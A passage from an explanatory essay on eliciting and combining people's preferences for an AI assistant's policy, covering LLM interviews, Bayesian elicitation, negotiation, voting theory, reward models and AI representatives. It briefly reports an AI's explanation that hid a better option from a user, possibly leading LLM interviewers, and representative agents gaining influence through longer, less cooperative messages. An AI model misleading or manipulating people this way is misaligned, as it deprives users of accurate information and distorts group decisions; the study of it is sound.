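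In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave 388 participants five minutes either to answer GPT-4's questions or to state their preferences another way, such as by writing instructions. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements about which articles they would read, which email addresses a program should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. On a measure that rewards learning quickly, interviews beat written instructions in seven of ten comparisons, though the differences on the moral questions were not statistically significant. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing instructions.

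The written instructions were sometimes wrong. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with personas played by a language model. This worked fairly well for articles and email addresses but not for the moral questions, which is a reason to be cautious about simulating decision makers when the subject is values.

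*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that combines a language model with a statistical program. The language model lists features that might matter, such as whether a news article is about science. The statistical program chooses the most informative comparison, and the language model puts it into words. With about 40 participants per version, OPEN predicted people's choices of articles better than either component alone. Given the same answers, the statistical program also predicted choices better than the language model, much as the weighted sum did in the heart transplant study. Participants' own rankings of the features predicted their choices poorly.

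People may not notice when an interview has gone badly. Participants who answered comparisons written by the language model alone first felt the questions covered their preferences well. After choosing between real articles, they rated the coverage much lower. Both studies measured how well the software predicted choices, and neither tested whether an interview leads people to a compromise they would still endorse later.

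### Keeping the interviewer honest

All these systems fill gaps in what the person has said. ParetoChat instructs the language model to make a reasonable assumption when a request is ambiguous, LILO supplies dozens of comparisons that nobody made, and OPEN starts from the language model's own ranking of the features. The decision maker stated none of the numbers in the reference point (50, 50, 60). The software should therefore mark which numbers it filled in, and ask the person whenever the answer would change the proposal. For example, an autonomy target of 55 leads to B and one of 60 leads to D, so the software should ask which target is closer to what the person wants.

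Ceyhan recommends showing people the extracted parameters and letting them correct them. This works best for target levels. The courier user could have seen that delay had a weight of 0.8, but few people can tell whether that is right. For the company, the software could show that it interpreted the request as an autonomy score of about 60, that the best match is D, and that D would be 15 points less helpful and less safe than B. The decision maker can object to that without knowing about scalarization.

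The software should produce these figures directly from the solver, because a language model's explanation can be wrong. In Ceyhan's sample conversation, the user asks for a delivery time of around 30 minutes. ParetoChat offers a plan that takes 34 minutes and costs €25,000, with the explanation that it searched for a time as close as possible to the target. But a 30-minute plan existed, at €100,000. Ceyhan attributes the choice to the user's earlier request for balance. The 34-minute plan may have been a good guess about what the user wanted, but the user never learned that 30 minutes was possible.

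A language model may also give too much weight to the latest message. Suppose a person says A is too risky, is shown C, and complains that C refuses too much. The model may then offer A again. Each reply addresses the latest complaint, but the model never offers B. PEBOL and OPEN are less prone to this because they combine the evidence from every answer. Software that keeps a record of both complaints can rule out A and C and offer B or D. When a new message contradicts an old one, the software should ask whether the person has changed their mind.

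Leading questions are harder to detect. "Should the assistant stop lecturing people?" and "Should the assistant leave out safety warnings?" could describe the same change, but would probably get different answers. A participant in Handa and colleagues' study complained that the chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Li and colleagues found no sign that the interviews had shifted people's judgements, but they had only 20 to 30 participants for each method and task, and the interviewer had no stake in the answers. The result may not hold when a company's own assistant conducts the interview.

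Comparing randomly chosen groups, as described earlier, would show whether the wording changed the outcome. The company could also end every interview with a step that doesn't use the language model. It would show the decision maker the proposed policy next to its closest rival, with scores and sample answers for both, and ask which they prefer.

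## Combining the values of many people

Most interactive methods assume that the same person answers every question. Each answer updates a model of that person's value function, and the model determines the next question. If one committee member prefers policy A to C and another prefers C to A, no value function fits both answers, so robust ordinal regression would have no functions left. A Bradley–Terry model would treat the contradiction as noise. A group also has to decide who answers which questions, who sees the answers and what happens when somebody objects. Pajasmaa's survey of multiobjective optimization with several decision makers therefore covers the type of group and how its members will work together.

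People can disagree about how much a value matters, what it means, or whether it should count at all. Two people who both want a safe assistant may give safety different weights. They may also define safety differently, with one thinking of overdoses and the other of offensive language. A third person may want the assistant to respect religious teaching, which the other two think should not be the company's concern.

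Combining people's weights makes sense only when they disagree about how much each objective matters. If people mean different things by "safety", averaging their weights mixes answers to two different questions, so the analyst should split the objective in two. If they disagree about whether a value counts at all, giving it even a small weight sides with those who think it does.

### Two people and four policies

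Suppose the company asks a patient advocate and a safety officer for target levels. The advocate wants (80, 30, 50) and the officer wants (30, 80, 50). The table gives each policy's largest shortfall from each person's targets, as a fraction of the objective's range. The last column does the same for the average of the two sets of targets, (55, 55, 50).

| Policy | Advocate's shortfall | Officer's shortfall | Larger of the two | Shortfall from average targets |
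|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| C | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

If only one person's preferences counted, the advocate would get A and the officer would get C, and each of these is the worst of the four for the other person. Averaging the targets leads to B. Choosing the policy that is best for whoever is least satisfied also leads to B, because B has the smallest value in the "larger of the two" column. Under B, each person is 25 points short on the objective they care about most.

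The two rules can disagree in a larger group. Suppose every member shares either the advocate's targets or the officer's. Averaging leads to B as long as each camp has more than a quarter of the members, and otherwise the larger camp gets its favourite. Protecting the least satisfied person leads to B even if 999 members want A and one wants C. The second rule stops a majority from ignoring a small group, but it lets one person with extreme targets keep everyone else from getting the option they prefer.

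Averaging weights, as the heart transplant study did, cannot produce this compromise. Suppose the advocate puts 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.2 on each of the other objectives, and the officer puts 0.6 on harm avoidance and 0.2 on each of the others. The average weights are then 0.4 for helpfulness, 0.4 for harm avoidance and 0.2 for the third objective. A and C tie at 58 points, and B gets 54. One more person on either side would break the tie between A and C, but B would still lose because a weighted sum can never select it.

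### Negotiating a common target

An average is only a calculation, and nobody has agreed to it. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions*, made it the starting point of a negotiation:

1. Each member states a target for every objective, including those that matter mainly to others.
2. The computer finds the best match for each member's targets and for the average targets, and shows everyone all the results.
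3. Each member moves their targets towards the match for the average by at least an agreed share β of the distance:

new target = old target + β × (common proposal − old target).

4. The group repeats this until the targets meet or somebody refuses to move.

With β at 0.4, the advocate's targets move from (80, 30, 50) to (70, 40, 50) and then to (64, 46, 50), while the officer's make the mirror-image moves. After one round, the advocate's targets still lead to A and the officer's to C, but after two rounds both lead to B. Wierzbicki proved that a slightly modified version of the procedure converges when the set of attainable scores is convex, meaning it includes every average of two attainable options. A list of four policies does not meet this condition, although the procedure works in this case.

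If the group's targets are easy to exceed, the computer also has to divide the surplus. One formula, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, maximizes the product of the members' gains. Gains of 3 and 3 have a product of 9, while gains of 5 and 1 have a product of only 5, even though both add up to 6. Another formula maximizes the total but guarantees everyone a minimum share.

Wierzbicki also planned for deadlocks. Members who started with modest targets may feel that they have conceded too much, and the group can then start again. Others may think they could do better alone. If they are willing to cooperate, the computer works out what they would achieve by deciding for themselves, then looks for a joint plan that gives them at least as much. If they are unwilling, it plays against them to show how much they could lose, though Wierzbicki admits that this exercise has only psychological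 value.

This favours people who can act without the group. A company can launch an assistant without its users' consent, but the users need the company to launch it, so bargaining between them would start from very unequal positions.

### Voting, and the vote inside a reward model

Groups can also vote on finished options. *An Interactive Framework for Multi-Person, Multiobjective Decisions* (Lewis and Butler, 1993) combines an interactive search with a tool for ranking options and a procedure for forming a consensus ranking. With voting, the analyst doesn't have to compare one person's numbers with another's, but loses information about how strongly people feel.

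The result depends on the voting rule. If the advocate and the officer each vote for their favourite policy, A and C tie and B gets no votes, although both rank it second. The *Borda rule* gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Based on their shortfalls, the advocate ranks the policies A, B, D, C and the officer ranks them C, B, D, A. B wins with 4 points, while A and C get 3 each and D gets 2.

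Training a reward model on many people's comparisons is much like holding such an election. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, applies to this training. If the data are complete and every answer can have its own score, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers exactly as the Borda rule does. The Borda rule would rank B first for the advocate and the officer. It favours answers that most people find acceptable, though critics say this rewards blandness.

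Adding near-duplicates of an answer can change the winner. Suppose developers add two slightly worse copies of A. The advocate and the officer both rank A above its copies, so A's total rises to 7 while B's rises only to 6. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but this requires a definition of "close".

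Actual reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because they use one set of parameters to score all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can violate even unanimity. A model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features may rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

### What no rule can deliver

Majority preferences can be circular even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose the advocate ranks A over B over C, a pharmacist ranks B over C over A, and a lawyer who dislikes half-measures ranks C over A over B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the company picks, a majority would prefer another.

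Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions. The group must prefer x to y if everyone does, its order of x and y must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's ranking may always prevail. The Borda rule fails the second condition, because adding copies of A put A ahead of B even though nobody had changed how they ranked those two.

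A group can avoid breaking the circle arbitrarily by choosing at random. A *maximal lottery* sets the probabilities so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote. For the advocate, the pharmacist and the lawyer, it gives each policy a one-third chance. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. According to Halpern and colleagues, its worst-case loss of average utility is essentially the smallest that any rule can guarantee from anonymous pairwise comparisons. But as with the coin toss between A and C, people may object to leaving the choice to chance.

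Comparisons also leave out information needed to apply fairer rules. One answer might give everybody 2 units of utility, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that favors equality would select the first answer. With only one comparison from each person, a program can't determine which answer such a rule would select. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain assumptions, so asking each rater a second question may be more useful than recruiting another rater.

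Arrow's theorem does not apply to rules that use target levels, because they work with numbers, but these rules assume that different people's numbers are comparable. In the table, 25 missing points of helpfulness for the advocate count the same as 25 missing points of safety for the officer. If the officer's shortfalls mattered more than twice as much, protecting the least satisfied person would mean choosing C instead of B.

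No instrument can measure this. Payments like those Whitfill and Slocum asked about don't provide a reliable common unit, because rich people can pay more than poor people for the same benefit. One reply is that equal scaling is a decision about fairness, like giving every citizen one vote, and not a measurement. This is reasonable if the company says so openly and checks how large the differences between people would have to be to change its choice.

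### Separate policies for separate groups

The company could also give A to the advocate and C to the officer. Then nobody has to compromise, but this works only when one person's choice has little effect on others. Two hospitals can't both have the same donor heart, and an assistant that helps one user make a weapon endangers people who didn't choose its policy.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models without sorting people into groups first. For each pair of answers, the share of reward models that prefer one answer should match the share of people who do. About 1/ε models are enough to keep the average squared difference between these shares below ε. Developers then train a language model on each reward model. They can show users answers from several of these models, let users pick a model, or choose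 one at random for each request. The researchers keep the set small partly because a separate model for every user could create echo chambers.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) separate what a value means from how much it matters. They assume that a society largely agrees on the meanings but contains groups that weight the values differently. Each behaviour gets a score for each value, and each group judges the behaviour by the sum of these scores under its own weights. Their algorithm learns the meanings by asking each member which of two behaviours better serves each value, and the weights by asking which behaviour the member prefers overall. It then alternates between assigning members to the group whose weights best predict their choices and adjusting the scores and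 weights to fit the answers. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that takes a group's weights as input, and it asks members about behaviours that this policy produces.

The researchers tested the method on 15 simulated firefighters, who balanced professional practice against saving lives regardless of the consequences, and 28 simulated users of a self-driving car, who balanced reaching the destination against safety and comfort. On new pairs of behaviours, the method reproduced 97 percent of the firefighters' overall preferences and 91 percent of the car users', compared with 92 and 89 percent for an existing method. The gap was wider for the meaning of safety in the car test, where the new method scored 88 percent and the existing one 75 percent.

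The program sorted the firefighters' five sets of weights into four groups in eight of ten runs and into five groups in the other two. It sorted the car users' 14 sets into between four and six groups. Fewer than half of the firefighter groups' policies were exactly on the true Pareto front, though the policies were generally close to it.

In each test, all the simulated agents defined values the same way, so the study could not show what happens when people disagree about what safety is.

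An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), used real data on travel choices to divide about 388 travellers into three groups. The groups had roughly 262, 88 and 38 members, and put most of their weight on comfort, time and cost respectively. The group that valued time most had more than twice the average share of business travellers, which suggests that the groups reflect real differences between travellers. Averaging everyone's weights would give about 0.69 for comfort, 0.18 for time and 0.13 for cost. These weights fit none of the groups and give very little influence to the people who cared most about cost.

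### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) reject both averaging and voting. They argue that people often disagree because they have different situations in mind, and that people's values improve as they learn. An average loses the information about which situations people had in mind and how their values improved.

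Their method, *moral graph elicitation*, uses no weights. GPT-4 interviews each participant about what an assistant should consider when answering a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about abortion. It asks what participants pay attention to when making similar choices, and keeps only what matters to them for its own sake. It then writes the result on a "values card", which participants can edit. This shows where participants mean different things by the same word. "Honesty", for example, may mean matching one's claims to the evidence, choosing words that nobody will misunderstand, or speaking from the heart when it is hard.

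Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another, and judge whether that person became wiser. The new value counts as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that context, perhaps because the new value makes clear what really mattered or balances the old one against another concern. When a majority agrees that the person became wiser, the program draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. It then ranks the values with PageRank, which gives a value more credit when the values it improves on are highly ranked.

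A sample of 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and politics, took a median of 15 minutes to complete the process. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows between them, with only one small cycle. About 89 percent felt the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought their own value was placed fairly. "Informed autonomy", the value mentioned most often by women who had considered an abortion, rose towards the top as more people took part, whereas it slipped slightly under a simple vote count.

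For the advocate and the officer, the interview might show that one is thinking of routine questions about medicines and the other of users in crisis. An assistant could then follow A in one context and C in the other. If they have the same context in mind and still disagree, the graph may contain a balancing value that both accept. If it doesn't, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate models or a vote.

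The agreement may be partly due to GPT-4, which wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive story could sway participants. A good test would show half of the participants a story in which someone makes the opposite change. The graph also doesn't show how much of one value to give up for another, and the researchers did not train a model on it.

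### Sending an AI representative

Few people have time to take part in every decision about AI. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) have an AI agent interview each person and then argue on their behalf in a group discussion, while another agent drafts the policy.

In trials with simulated people, the agents wrote rules for swarms of AI systems and agreed at the earliest opportunity in each of 1,000 discussions. General statements were too easy to accept, so the researchers had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities included consent for using personal data and limits on government surveillance. Asking about trade-offs revealed disagreements that had not shown up with the general statements.

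The 746 human participants, recruited to match the US population, each tried three processes. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they discussed a budget themselves with four AI agents playing other people, 6.9 when they sent an agent to speak for them, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Sending an agent closed about half the gap between the single AI system and taking part in person. It closed 68 percent of the gap on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82 percent on a measure of fairness. Some participants felt they had no control, and one said their agent was "steamrolled".

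No participant had to reach an agreement with another person, so the study measured how people feel about being represented, not whether agents can settle real disputes. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent took part for them, so people who stay out of the discussion may learn slightly less from it.

### Answering strategically

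When several people's answers affect the outcome, some may gain by exaggerating. Suppose the advocate asks for (100, 0, 50) instead of (80, 30, 50). The average target becomes (65, 40, 50), which A and B each miss by 10 points on one objective. The small sum in the achievement function then breaks the tie for A, the advocate's favourite.

Protecting the least satisfied person would still lead to B here. But if the officer had asked for only 70 on harm avoidance, the advocate could get A under that rule too, by raising the helpfulness target to 100. Exaggerating would then help the advocate and hurt the officer, whose request was more moderate.

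In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voting has the same weakness. If a voting rule picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one person always decides the winner or a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by ranking the options dishonestly.

The company can still make manipulation harder. If it accepts only targets between the nadir and ideal points, from 30 to 90 for helpfulness and harm avoidance, both of the advocate's tricks fail. In a larger group, it could use the median target, which doesn't move when someone already above it asks for more. But the median can ignore a large minority. If 60 percent of a group shared the advocate's targets and 40 percent the officer's, the median would lead to A.

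AI representatives can also be manipulative. In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. Stating a preferred budget in numbers helped, but exaggerating it helped less than stating it honestly. The researchers suggest limiting how often each agent can speak but have not tested this.

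### Choosing whom to ask

Whoever selects the participants can influence the result, even if every answer is honest and the rule for combining answers is fair. The studies of moral graphs and AI representatives both recruited Americans through Prolific, an online research platform, so they missed people in other countries and Americans who don't use such platforms. Klingefjord and colleagues say their results might not hold in Nigeria or China.

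A representative sample of users might not be enough either, since an assistant's advice on medication also affects patients' families and doctors. One response is to include more of the people a decision affects most, but then somebody has to judge who they are. Moral graph elicitation avoids choosing experts in advance by letting other participants recognize their insight, but this works only if the sample includes experts.

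The company can at least check how much the choice of participants matters. If it averages targets and everyone has either the advocate's target or the officer's, it will choose B whenever the advocate's camp makes up between 25 and 75 percent of the group. A rough sample is good enough if the camp's true share is near 50 percent. If the share is near 75 percent, recruiting a few different people could change the policy for everyone, so the company should collect more answers before it decides.
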